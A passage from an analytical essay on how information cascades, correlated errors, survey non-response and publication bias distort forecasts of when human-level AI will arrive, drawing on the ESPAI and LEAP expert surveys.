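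Cascades break easily because they rest on little evidence. News that is weaker than one person's private signal can make people use their own signals again. Public information also makes the eventual outcome more accurate. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that, with *p* at 0.75, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. That rises to 86% with an average of one public signal per thousand people, and to 98% with ten.

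The forecasters who changed their dates in November 2026, after METR's study of Anthropic, could have been in a cascade that broke. But people who had formed their views independently would also change them together after hearing strong evidence.

AI timelines fit the cascade model less well than they may seem to. Many forecasters publish their reasons, and if later people could see all the earlier signals, enough contrary evidence would eventually change the group's view. A forecast is also a date rather than a yes or no, so someone who moves from 2040 to 2037 reveals which way their evidence points. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a 1991 paper by Lee showing that people generally converge on the right choice when they can choose from a continuous range. A true cascade therefore seems more likely when people decide whether to join an AI company or fund a project than when they forecast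 a year.

A later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), concludes that learning from others can pool information efficiently but can also stop a group from learning at all. In forecasts of AI timelines, the more common problem is probably the double-counting that the forum post describes. People do use their own evidence, but they can't tell how much of each other's forecasts they have already counted.

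### Rewards for agreeing

In the cascade model, everyone copies because they want to be right, but people also have reasons to agree that have nothing to do with accuracy. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that groups may punish people who deviate, that some people like to conform, and that doing what others do sometimes has practical benefits. They also cite a model in which a manager imitates an earlier manager to look capable. Forecasters can have a similar motive, since being wrong alone makes them look more foolish than being wrong along with the whole profession, when they can say that nobody saw it coming.

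Agreement among colleagues who are protecting their reputations is harder to break than a cascade. Each new person who conforms makes dissent riskier for the others, whereas someone who joins a cascade adds nothing to its strength. A small piece of news that would end a cascade might therefore change several colleagues' minds without changing what they say publicly.

Groups can also reward disagreement with outsiders, which one reply to the forum post calls "anti-deference". If a community has already dismissed a sceptic such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, its members may become more confident that AGI is near when they hear him argue that today's methods can't produce it. Such an opinion depends on others as much as a copied one does. It is unclear how much any of this affects AI timeline forecasts, because people who agree for the sake of their careers have little reason to admit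 it.

### What happens when people see each other's estimates

In an experiment that paid people only for being close to the truth, not for agreeing, their estimates still converged. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, divided 144 students in Zurich into twelve groups of twelve. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered six factual questions, such as how long the Swiss-Italian border is and how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. They gave five estimates for each question. Between rounds, they saw the group's average for two questions, everyone's estimates for another two, and no information about the others' estimates for the remaining two.

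The groups' first estimates were fairly accurate, as long as extreme guesses didn't count too much. The actual number of murders was 198. The ordinary average of the first estimates was 838 because a few students guessed far too high, but the geometric mean, which is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the estimates, was 174.

When students could see others' estimates, the spread within each group shrank sharply, but the group's collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The truth also tended to fall nearer the edge of the group's range. To contain it, a range around the middle estimate had to include about one more estimate on each side than when students answered alone. Students who saw others' estimates also grew more confident relative to those who answered alone.

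Lorenz and colleagues use an identity that makes it easier to see who gained and who lost:

average squared error of individuals = squared error of the group's average + spread of the estimates.

The spread is the average squared distance of the estimates from the group's average. If the spread falls while the group's error stays the same, the average individual error must fall too. So the students were sensible to use each other's estimates, and their own answers typically improved. But an outsider who saw twelve similar answers and concluded that the group must know would be misled, because the group's average was no more accurate than before.

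Unlike AI forecasters, these students saw only numbers, so they couldn't point out mistakes in each other's reasoning. Lorenz and colleagues also found that the harm was smaller for easier questions and when people were more confident in their answers. The group's error also fell slightly, especially when students saw the average. High guesses had pulled that average above most students' estimates, which were generally too low, so moving towards it happened to help.

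*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) describes a simulation that reproduces the results of an earlier experiment. It argues that the effect of social influence depends on how diverse and how accurate a group was before its members saw each other's estimates, so it makes little sense to ask whether influence is good or bad for groups in general. For AI timelines, we usually don't know how diverse or accurate the group was at that point.

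### The effective number of opinions

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. They call the upper limits on what such a set can provide "remarkably low".

In the simplest case, all *n* forecasters are equally accurate and every pair has the same error correlation *r*, meaning the degree to which they are wrong in the same direction at the same time. Then

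effective number of opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The formula comes from comparing the variance, or expected squared error, of two averages. Suppose that each person's error has variance σ² and averages zero over many questions. The variance of the sum of *n* errors consists of *n* terms of σ², one per person, and n(n − 1) terms of rσ², one for each ordered pair of people. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the group's average:

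σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

An average of *m* fully independent forecasters has a variance of σ²/m. The two are equal when *m* is the effective number above.

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) had 2,778 respondents. If any two respondents' errors had a correlation of 0.1, they would count as 2,778 / (1 + 2,777 × 0.1), or about 10, independent forecasters. By the same formula, five colleagues with a correlation of 0.5 would count as 5/3, or about 1.7, independent forecasters, while five people from different professions with a correlation of 0.1 would count as 5/1.4, or about 3.6.

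| Error correlation | 5 forecasters are worth | 2,778 forecasters are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2,778 |
| 0.01 | 4.8 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The effective number of independent opinions can't exceed 1/*r*, however many people join. Each person's error has a part that everyone shares and a part that is their own, and the correlation *r* is the shared part's fraction of the total variance. The personal parts cancel out as the group grows, but the shared part is the same in every forecast, so averaging can't reduce it. For the same reason, averaging more answers doesn't reduce the bias from entry selection. If selection makes everyone in a field forecast six years too early, the average of ten thousand of their forecasts is also six years too early.

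Economists' forecasts go back far enough to show how highly correlated forecasters' errors can be. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) studied a quarterly US survey of professional forecasters from 1968 to 2023. They estimated an error correlation of 0.80 to 0.84 for forecasts of economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. The survey has had about 40 participants in recent decades, and by the formula, 40 such forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones on growth and 1.5 to 1.7 on inflation. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first five to ten forecasts.

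Economists could produce those figures without copying each other, because they use much the same data and an unexpected recession makes them all wrong in the same direction. A sudden breakthrough, or a long period without progress, could surprise AI forecasters in the same way. Whatever the cause, a high correlation between forecasters' errors limits how much a large group can know.

Diebold and colleagues prove that the formula for the error of an average still holds when forecasters are not equally accurate, as long as it describes the typical result across all groups of a given size. In that case, *r* is the average covariance between pairs of forecasters divided by the forecasters' average variance, and the effective number counts forecasters of average accuracy.

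Other work on combining experts reaches similar conclusions. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, explain why adding an expert usually helps very little when that expert's views correlate with those of the existing experts. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, considers experts' opinions to be typically strongly dependent on one another and suggests training experts in ways that keep their opinions relatively independent.

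### Correlated errors and shared knowledge

The *r* in the formula refers to errors, and we can learn little about errors from agreement alone. If ten engineers independently calculate that a bridge can carry 40 tonnes, and they are right, their agreement does no harm. People who disagree can also have highly correlated errors. Suppose one forecaster expects human-level AI in 2035 and another in 2045, and it arrives in 2070. Their forecasts were ten years apart, but both were decades too early, possibly for the same reason.

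The staff of a laboratory may all give similar dates because they have seen the same excellent evidence. It would therefore be a mistake to assume a correlation of 0.8 from their agreement alone and treat them as little more than one independent opinion.

Nobody can measure the correlation between experts' errors until their forecasts resolve. Diebold and colleagues could do it because they had more than fifty years of quarterly forecasts to compare with what happened. Human-level AI will arrive only once, if at all. Its arrival would show whether most forecasts were too early or too late, but a single event can't show how correlated the errors tend to be. Forecasts of AI progress over the next year or two resolve sooner and could provide a rough estimate, though colleagues whose errors are independent over that period might still share a large error about 2050.

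The values of 0.1 and 0.5 are therefore only illustrations, and the table shows how much the result depends on them. If the correlation among ESPAI's respondents were 0.01, the survey would be equivalent to nearly a hundred independent opinions, and if it were 0.5, only two. The formula does show that a survey's size is a poor guide to its reliability. With a large survey, researchers can measure the average opinion with a narrow margin of error, but that opinion could still be far from the truth.

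### The case for close-knit groups

Most people are not good at developing an original view of a large subject alone. They do better with colleagues who share their starting assumptions. The formula leaves out this benefit because it takes people's opinions as given, so it makes close-knit groups look wasteful.

Colleagues who share assumptions can build on an unusual idea without defending its premises in every conversation. A few propose new ideas, while others fill in the details, find connections and work out the practical implications. They also feel less pressure to defer to outsiders, who may reject a conclusion only because they never accepted the assumptions behind it. An idea that sounds absurd by itself can make sense once people have worked out the ideas around it. If everyone immediately adopted the average opinion, nobody would do that work, and an unusual but correct idea might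 be lost.

Epoch AI, where Erdil and Barnett worked, was a group of this kind. Several people there developed a view that combined long timelines, eventual explosive economic growth, and optimism about making AI do what people want. The combination was new, though few of the ideas were. Many people concerned about AI risk disagreed with it, but it gave them a serious alternative to argue with, whether or not it was right. The forum post similarly concedes that people should do serious work on different assumptions about timelines, and that because people tend to work in groups, whole groups will end up sharing an assumption.

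The arithmetic partly supports this defence, because several close-knit groups that think differently are much better than one large consensus. If 25 people form five groups of five, with an error correlation of 0.5 within each group and 0.1 between groups, they are worth 5 independent forecasters. They would be worth 1.9 if all 25 belonged to a single group with a correlation of 0.5.

But 25 people with a correlation of 0.1 between every pair would be worth 7.4 independent opinions. Being close-knit therefore reduces the number of independent opinions even when there are several groups, and that loss is worthwhile only if the groups produce ideas or evidence that unconnected people wouldn't have found. That seems plausible for a subject as complicated as the future of AI, but it's hard to test, because nobody can observe the ideas that a more scattered field would have had.

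Protection from outside pressure also keeps out good criticism. Members of a group often find outsiders' objections confused or irrelevant, and outsiders feel the same about the group's arguments. This can happen because the two sides have different background assumptions or because one of them is wrong, and it can be very difficult to tell which from inside the group. The same protection that could help a correct but unpopular idea survive could also help a wrong one survive.

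### One more colleague or one outsider

The formula implies that asking one person from a different profession can improve a forecast more than asking many more colleagues. Suppose five colleagues' errors have a correlation of 0.5, so their average is worth 1.7 independent opinions. Asking twenty more people from the same office raises this to 1.9, and no number of them could raise it above 2. Asking one person from a different profession instead, whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 with the colleagues', raises it to 2.1.

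The outsider doesn't have to be as good a forecaster as the colleagues. If the outsider's typical error were a third larger than theirs, the average of all six forecasts would still be worth about 2.0 independent opinions, as much as the average from an unlimited number of colleagues.

Surveys can also gain more from adding people in another profession than from adding more people in the same one. If ESPAI's respondents had a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the survey would be worth about 10 independent forecasters, and recruiting another thousand AI researchers would raise that number by about 0.01. Suppose the organisers instead surveyed 100 people from another profession, who also had a correlation of 0.1 with each other but only 0.05 with the AI researchers. The midpoint between the two groups' averages would be worth about 13 independent forecasters.

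Accuracy still matters, especially in small groups. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* models forecasters of different types, where people of the same type make more similar errors than people of different types. In this model, most members of a small group should be of the most accurate type. In a large group, most members should be of the type whose errors are least correlated with each other, because individual errors mostly cancel out and shared ones remain. Someone who can consult only three people about AI should probably choose mostly those who know most about it, while someone designing a survey of thousands should care more about how many professions and schools of thought it covers.

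People with different job titles can still make the same errors. An economist who got a timeline from an AI researcher's podcast may add less than a second AI researcher who worked one out independently. It helps to ask each person how they arrived at their timeline and whose work they relied on, as the forum post recommends.

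## Who is asked, who answers and who is quoted

People usually learn what a profession thinks about AI from surveys or the news. Survey researchers start with a list of people to invite, called the sampling frame, which may leave out people with particular views. Only some of those invited reply, and if their opinions differ from those of the people who don't, the result has participation bias. News coverage is also selective, because writers and editors repeat some forecasts far more often than others.

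The 2023 round of ESPAI is a good case for studying who is asked and who answers, because Grace and colleagues documented both in detail. They published their paper in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, two years after running the survey.

### The list of invitees

Grace and colleagues tried to invite everyone who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Messages to 1,607 of those addresses bounced or failed, which left 18,459 that worked, or about 85% of the names.

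The rule is transparent, since nobody had to judge who counts as an expert. It also lets in many people fairly new to the subject. The median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years.

The survey leaves out anyone who published elsewhere that year or didn't publish. In 2024 Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from several AI researchers. One of them, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the list had no AI ethics conferences, such as FAccT and AIES.

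Adding venues doesn't always change the answers. The 2022 round had covered only NeurIPS and ICML, so Grace and colleagues checked whether researchers from the four new venues had different views. Their dates for HLMI differed from those of the NeurIPS and ICML group by about three months. But all six venues are mainly technical, so this check gives little evidence of how ethics researchers would have answered.

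Researchers at AI companies who no longer publish are probably a more important omission. Someone who published from a university in 2021 and then joined a company that keeps its results secret would not have been on the list. Even people who published in 2022 may have changed jobs and lost their old email address by October 2023, which could explain some of the bounced messages.

These people probably expect AI sooner than those on the list. When Sacher and colleagues asked people about their own jobs, more than half of Anthropic staff thought AI could take over at least 80% of their work by 2030, compared with only 5% of US workers. Many of those staff are not researchers, and doing most of one person's job is much easier than reaching HLMI, but the difference is large.

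Still, leaving them out would have little effect on the average. Suppose the list is missing 1,000 company researchers who expect HLMI 20 years sooner than everyone else. If they were added, they would make up about 5% of the list and move the average one year earlier. That is a small error if the aim is to find out what AI researchers think. But if these 1,000 people have seen evidence that nobody else has, the survey is missing something important, and inviting them wouldn't fix that because their answers would still count for only 5% of the total.

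### The people who replied

Grace and colleagues received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. They tried to give people reasons to answer that were unrelated to their opinions. They first offered $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, to a random 5% of the invitees and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers extended the offer to everyone. They also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people with strong views about danger had little to react to.

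A response rate of 15% is fairly ordinary for a survey of this kind. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. Response rates in surveys of AI researchers vary a good deal. Zhang and colleagues got replies from 524 of the 2,652 people they contacted in 2019 (20%), while a 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers got replies from 327 of 6,323 (5%).

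You can't tell from the response rate alone whether a survey is biased. If the 85% who didn't reply held the same opinions as those who did, their absence wouldn't bias the results. To look for differences between the two groups, Grace and colleagues looked up public information about random samples of 369 responders and 589 non-responders. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among responders as among non-responders, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

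Mitchell ignored a survey invitation, as with most emails from strangers asking for more work, and told Scientific American that such surveys probably attract junior people who get less email. The citation figures support that guess. However, Grace and colleagues found that neither citations nor time in the field had a significant effect on when respondents expected HLMI. Those comparisons used groups of only 36 to 65 people, so they could easily have missed a difference of several years.

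The larger problem is that Grace and colleagues could look up where non-responders worked but not what they believed. Comparing non-responders with responders can therefore reveal bias only if the bias is related to an observable trait, such as region.

### Correcting for the missing replies from Asia

In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents who did their undergraduate studies in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who studied in North America. In 2023, they expected it 11 years sooner than all other respondents combined. People in Asia were also less likely to reply, so the survey's date for HLMI is probably slightly too late.

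Of the 1,609 respondents in the regional comparison, 624, or 39%, had studied in Asia. If people who had studied in Asia were 84% as likely as the average invitee to reply, they made up about 46% of the invitees (39 / 0.84). By a rough calculation, raising their share of the answers by 7 percentage points to match would move the average forecast about 0.8 years earlier (0.07 × the 11-year gap between the two groups).

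The two figures may describe slightly different groups. In the paper, the 84% refers to people in Asia, while the 11 years refers to people who studied there, many of whom now work elsewhere. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 reply to the survey's critics, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, applies the 84% to people who studied in Asia. The correction is small either way, because even if every invitee had studied in Asia, the average would move only about 7 years earlier.

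### When opinion itself affects who replies

A direct link between people's opinions and their willingness to answer could bias the results more, but nobody has measured one. In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published a formula for the bias such a link causes.

Give each invitee a 1 if they replied and a 0 if they didn't. Let *f* be the share who replied, σ the standard deviation of opinions among all the invitees, and ρ the correlation between a person's opinion and their 1 or 0. Then

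error of the survey's average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ.

The formula follows from the fact that the average opinion of those who replied differs from the average of all invitees by the covariance between opinion and replying, divided by *f*. The covariance is ρ × σ × √(f(1 − f)), because √(f(1 − f)) is the standard deviation of the ones and zeros that record who replied. Dividing the covariance by *f* gives the formula.

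For the 2023 survey, *f* is 2,778 / 18,459, or 0.15, and √((1 − *f*)/*f*) is about 2.4. If the correlation ρ were only 0.05, the survey's average would be off by 0.12 standard deviations. A random sample of *m* people who all reply has a typical error of σ/√*m*, which is also 0.12 standard deviations when *m* is about 70. With that correlation, the survey's 2,778 replies would therefore estimate the average invitee's opinion about as accurately as 70 replies from such a sample.

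A correlation of 0.05 between invitees' views and whether they reply is hard to notice. Suppose half of the invitees expect AI early and half expect it late. If 16.8% of the early half and 13.3% of the late half replied, the correlation would be 0.05, and 56% of respondents would expect AI early, compared with 50% of invitees.

The formula uses the share of people who replied, not the number of replies. ESPAI grew from 738 respondents in 2022 to 2,778 in 2023, but its response rate fell from 17% to 15%, so the same correlation would have biased the larger survey slightly more. Inviting more people makes a survey look more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

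The size of the error in years depends on how widely opinions vary. If the standard deviation were 20 years, an error of 0.12 standard deviations would be about 2.4 years. The error could go in either direction, since people may answer because they are excited about AI or because they think the excitement is foolish and want to say so.

By the same formula, ρ would have to be about 0.42 to produce an error of one standard deviation, enough to make the survey wrong by decades. If the invitees were split evenly between early and late dates, that would mean nobody in one half replied. So participation bias could easily make the survey far less precise than its size suggests, but it's unlikely to have moved the date for HLMI from, say, 2070 to 2047.

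These 70 replies help show how well the survey captures what AI researchers believe, but not how accurate those beliefs are. They are also not equivalent to 70 independent opinions.

### Did people decline because of their views?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the survey's questions and declined to take part because many were written from what he called the "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

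The critics were mainly concerned with the survey's best-known risk result, a median 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. The same objection applies to its timelines, because people who think human-level AI is a fantasy may not want to spend 15 minutes answering questions about it. Some critics also distrusted the survey because AI Impacts had received money from funders linked to effective altruism, including Open Philanthropy.

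Grace replies to the funding objection that AI Impacts found it easy to raise money for this work and so had little reason to please anyone. Grace adds that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on that and then introduce bias to satisfy the funder. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of deliberate distortion, but it doesn't address the possibility that people who share a funder's interests also share its view of which questions are worth asking.

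Grace has stronger evidence about the people who saw the questions. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 (15%) left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages before they had to answer, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. If the questions had put off large numbers of sceptics, many more people should have quit partway through.

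These figures also limit how many people could have behaved like Dietterich. Of the 15,681 non-responders, 492, or about 3%, opened the survey and left. Nearly all the others never opened it, so they didn't decline after reading its questions. Some could have recognised AI Impacts or remembered an earlier round, as Dietterich apparently did. In 2022, Grace sent invitations with various logos and affiliations and saw no systematic difference in response rates, but AI Impacts concedes that this was not a careful experiment.

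Grace acknowledges that people who work on AI safety probably reply more often than others. Some wrote to check that interested colleagues had received an invitation. Grace argues that there are too few of them to matter much, because only 10.3% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and 7.6% to when HLMI will arrive.

If this 7.6% replied at three times the rate of other invitees, they would make up 2.7% of the invitees. If they also expected HLMI 20 years sooner, their higher response rate would have moved the average date about one year earlier. That supports Grace's argument, though the group with firm opinions is larger than the 10.3% suggests. Grace and colleagues report that 1,113 respondents, or 40%, had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about those social impacts, and the survey's example of "a lot" was having thought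 enough to have one's own views. Nobody knows how many non-responders would say the same.

In 2024 AI Impacts added a link so that people who declined the survey could explain why. Only 12 of the tens of thousands of people invited used it. Two of them said, among other reasons, that such research could do harm, for example by encouraging people to campaign for slower AI progress or by drawing attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Both seem to be the kind of sceptic that critics think the survey misses, but 12 people are far too few to estimate how common such sceptics are.

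Grace also compares ESPAI with a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which was 53% larger but had a response rate of 4%. According to AI Impacts, O'Donovan and colleagues chose whom to invite in a way that outsiders can't check, apparently excluded 20% of the completed surveys, and didn't report trying to measure or reduce non-response bias. By Meng's formula, with a correlation of 0.05, a survey with a 4% response rate would be wrong by about 0.24 standard deviations, twice as much as ESPAI, and would be about as accurate as a random sample of only 17 people.

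This makes ESPAI the better survey of the two, but it doesn't show that ESPAI's bias is small. Grace suggests testing this by paying some invitees much more than $50 and seeing whether the extra people who reply have different opinions. If they gave the same dates as the other respondents, it would be much harder to argue that the remaining non-responders would change the result.

### Wording and selection compared

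Sarma and colleagues name both selection and the framing of questions as weaknesses of expert surveys. In ESPAI, framing has by far the larger measured effect. These are the years in which the combined forecasts reach 50% in each round:

| Round | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

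The HLMI question is about tasks, and the full automation question is about occupations. In 2023 their dates were 69 years apart. Selection can't explain this gap, because Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random within one pool of respondents. The HLMI date came from 1,714 people's answers and the full automation date from 774.

The two groups went through different steps before answering. Respondents asked about full automation first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all jobs. The HLMI group had no such preliminary questions and was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

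The correction for Asia moves the HLMI date by less than a year, and the four extra venues hardly moved it at all. What the researchers asked is therefore a bigger concern in ESPAI than who answered. That could change if someone found a strong direct link between people's opinions and whether they reply, but even a correlation of 0.05 would probably matter much less than the choice between asking about "tasks" and "occupations".

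The method of combining answers also affects the result. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting a curve to each person's answers and merging the curves both involve judgement. For example, when some respondents said that a probability would never reach the stated level, Grace and colleagues entered those answers as 100 million years, so these sceptics do count towards the result.

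Changes between survey rounds are easier to trust than the forecast dates themselves. The question wording stayed nearly the same, so its effect should largely cancel out in comparisons between rounds, as should participation bias if the same kinds of people kept replying. The forecast date for HLMI moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in the fourteen months to October 2023. ChatGPT's release during those months probably changed many researchers' minds, but it could also have changed who was interested enough to answer.

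AI Impacts has since published the results of the 2024 round as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The full title ends with "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that the forecast dates have become earlier again.

### Why early forecasts get repeated

Most people will never read a survey of AI researchers. They hear forecasts from books, interviews and headlines, which don't try to poll the whole profession. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why forecasts that AI will arrive soon are more likely to be written down and repeated than forecasts that it will arrive late.

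The simplest reason is that dangers and opportunities seem more pressing when they are close. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has good reason to write a book about it, and a publisher has good reason to print it, while someone who expects it in a hundred years will probably write about something else.

People also tend to say what they think others don't already believe. AI Impacts notes that "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work", though most people probably don't believe in homeopathy. This tendency favours unusual forecasts of any kind, including very late ones. Where everyone expects AI within a few years, for example, a podcast host may choose to invite someone who predicts 2080.

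Early forecasts are also more likely to be mentioned when people write about a particular period. AI Impacts imagines ten authors who each write a book about the year 2050 and who expect human-level AI in ten different decades of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, because it affects the world they are describing. Those who expect it later have no reason to bring it up. If we take the middle of each decade, the ten authors' average date is 2050, but the average of the dates that appear in their books is 2025. Even a careful reader of all ten books would think the authors expect human-level AI earlier, on average, than they do, although every author was honest.

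People who collect predictions can make this worse. Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor once bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The MIRI collection of public predictions recorded Kurzweil's "yes" as a prediction and left out Kapor's "no". It also included several estimates of 70 years from a group who had apparently been choosing between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never", but kept only the first of those answers. If the first option had been "within 30 years", the same people's "predictions" would have been 40 years earlier. AI Impacts later tried to remove such errors.

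To estimate the total effect, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys and found that the median date in surveys was somewhat less than a decade later, which it calls a very rough estimate. The comparison can't isolate the effect of publicity, because people who make public predictions may differ from survey respondents in other ways, including how they entered the field. The estimate also describes a time when far fewer people talked about AI, so the effect could be larger or smaller today.

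Surveys should suffer less from these problems. Answering one takes a few minutes, so it doesn't require the strong desire to make a point that writing a book does. Respondents usually decide to take part before they see the questions, and their answers are anonymous, so a striking one won't win them admiration. The share of invited people who respond is also much larger than the share of any profession that volunteers a public forecast.

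In November 2026, it was easy to see why people repeated early forecasts. When Lifland and colleagues concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027, they wrote that they wanted to publish "quickly given the urgency of the topic", and accepted that their modelling might contain errors. That was sensible if they were right. A group whose model produced a date of 2060 would have had no reason to hurry, and might not have published at all.

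Nine days later, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported in its headline that experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". The words "as soon as" give the early end of a range, and "experts" could mean any number of people. LEAP had asked experts that spring about a less demanding milestone, and their median forecast was 2050.

Experts disagree widely enough that a journalist can find one to support almost any date. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which describes LEAP's first results, attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between them and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. The vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' public warnings, so readers who know only the leaders' views will think that experts expect much faster progress than they do. The leaders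 may still be the better forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over the previous 18 months AI experts had expected too little progress and company leaders only slightly too much.

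## Do computer scientists, economists and company staff expect different dates?

LEAP asks several professions the same questions and finds very little difference between their forecasts. The gaps are larger between company leaders and other experts, and between experts and the public. Comparing professions is a fairly direct test of whether people who do similar work hold similar opinions about AI. If they do, an economist's forecast should usually be closer to another economist's than to a computer scientist's.

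### Who joined the panel

By November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one of LEAP's first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also took part.

The organisers of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* looked for the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. They invited the most-cited authors in AI and lead authors of the best-reviewed papers at two major conferences. For economists, they invited a standing panel of prominent US economists, attendees of conferences on the economics of AI, and the most-cited authors on AI, technology and growth. The company staff had contributed to leading AI models or worked for AI companies that had raised at least $500 million. The policy researchers came from 62 think tanks or AI programmes within them.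 Experts receive $2,000 a year for answering monthly surveys, plus prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

Few people accepted:

| Group | People on the list | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economists | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Company staff | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy researchers | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| All | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

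The organisers based these groups on how they found people, but later moved some panelists to the group that matched their current job, such as computer scientists who had joined a company. The other 59 panelists came by other routes, apparently mostly through recommendations from people already invited.

So few people accepted that even a weak link between their opinions and their willingness to take part could bias the averages. By Meng's formula, a correlation of 0.05 would shift the average for company staff by about 0.26 standard deviations and the average for economists by about 0.16. If sceptics were more likely to join from the companies and enthusiasts from economics, these shifts alone could hide a real gap of 0.4 standard deviations between the two groups.

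People at the top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited to LEAP but only 8% of those who answered. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the invitees and 28% of those who answered, though the organisers defined such ties broadly and included anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. When the organisers reweighted the answers to bring both groups close to their share of the invitees, the main results hardly changed. But reweighting can't recover the answers of several panelists who skip questions because they have inside knowledge, and who are among the people who know most about those questions.

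### The 408 comparisons

Most LEAP questions ask how far AI will have progressed by a given year, so a profession that expects AI sooner should predict more progress. The organisers compared all six pairs of professions on each of the 68 forecasts where it was clear whether a higher or lower answer meant more progress. Of these 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. The organisers considered this close to what chance would produce, and found no evidence that experts disagree because they work in different fields.

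If the professions had identical opinions, chance would produce about 20 significant results. If the 408 comparisons were also independent, 32 or more would come up only about 1% of the time, which would suggest that some of the differences are real. But they are far from independent. The 68 forecasts come from no more than 18 questions, because LEAP often asks for forecasts for several years and for low, middle and high estimates. An economist who expects a lot of self-driving taxis in 2027 will usually expect a lot in 2030 too. If the 408 comparisons contain only as much information as 40 independent ones, 7.8% of them being significant would be unremarkable.

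So the count gives little reason to think that the professions differ. It is weaker evidence that they agree, because the groups are small. With about 70 people in each of two groups, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of almost half a standard deviation, but it will miss a gap of a third of a standard deviation about half the time.

If experts' timelines have a standard deviation of 20 years, a single comparison between groups of this size would miss a six-year gap more than half the time. Six years is the bias that remained after learning in the earlier example of entry selection. LEAP can therefore rule out very large differences between professions, but not the moderate bias that entry selection would plausibly cause.

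LEAP is even less able to show whether staff at the leading AI companies have unusual views, because only 20 of its 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If those 20 expected progress to be one standard deviation faster than economists did, and the other 56 agreed with the economists, the average for all 76 would be only about a quarter of a standard deviation above the economists' average. A comparison of the two groups would detect that difference about a third of the time.

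Small groups are probably not the whole explanation, though. There were only 60 superforecasters, yet they differed significantly from the experts on about 30% of forecasts, nearly four times the rate for pairs of professions. The superforecasters usually expected less progress. For example, the median superforecaster expected self-driving cars to provide 8% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, compared with 20% for the median expert. If economists had differed from computer scientists as much as superforecasters differed from experts, LEAP should have found many more than 32 significant results.

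### Why the professions might look alike

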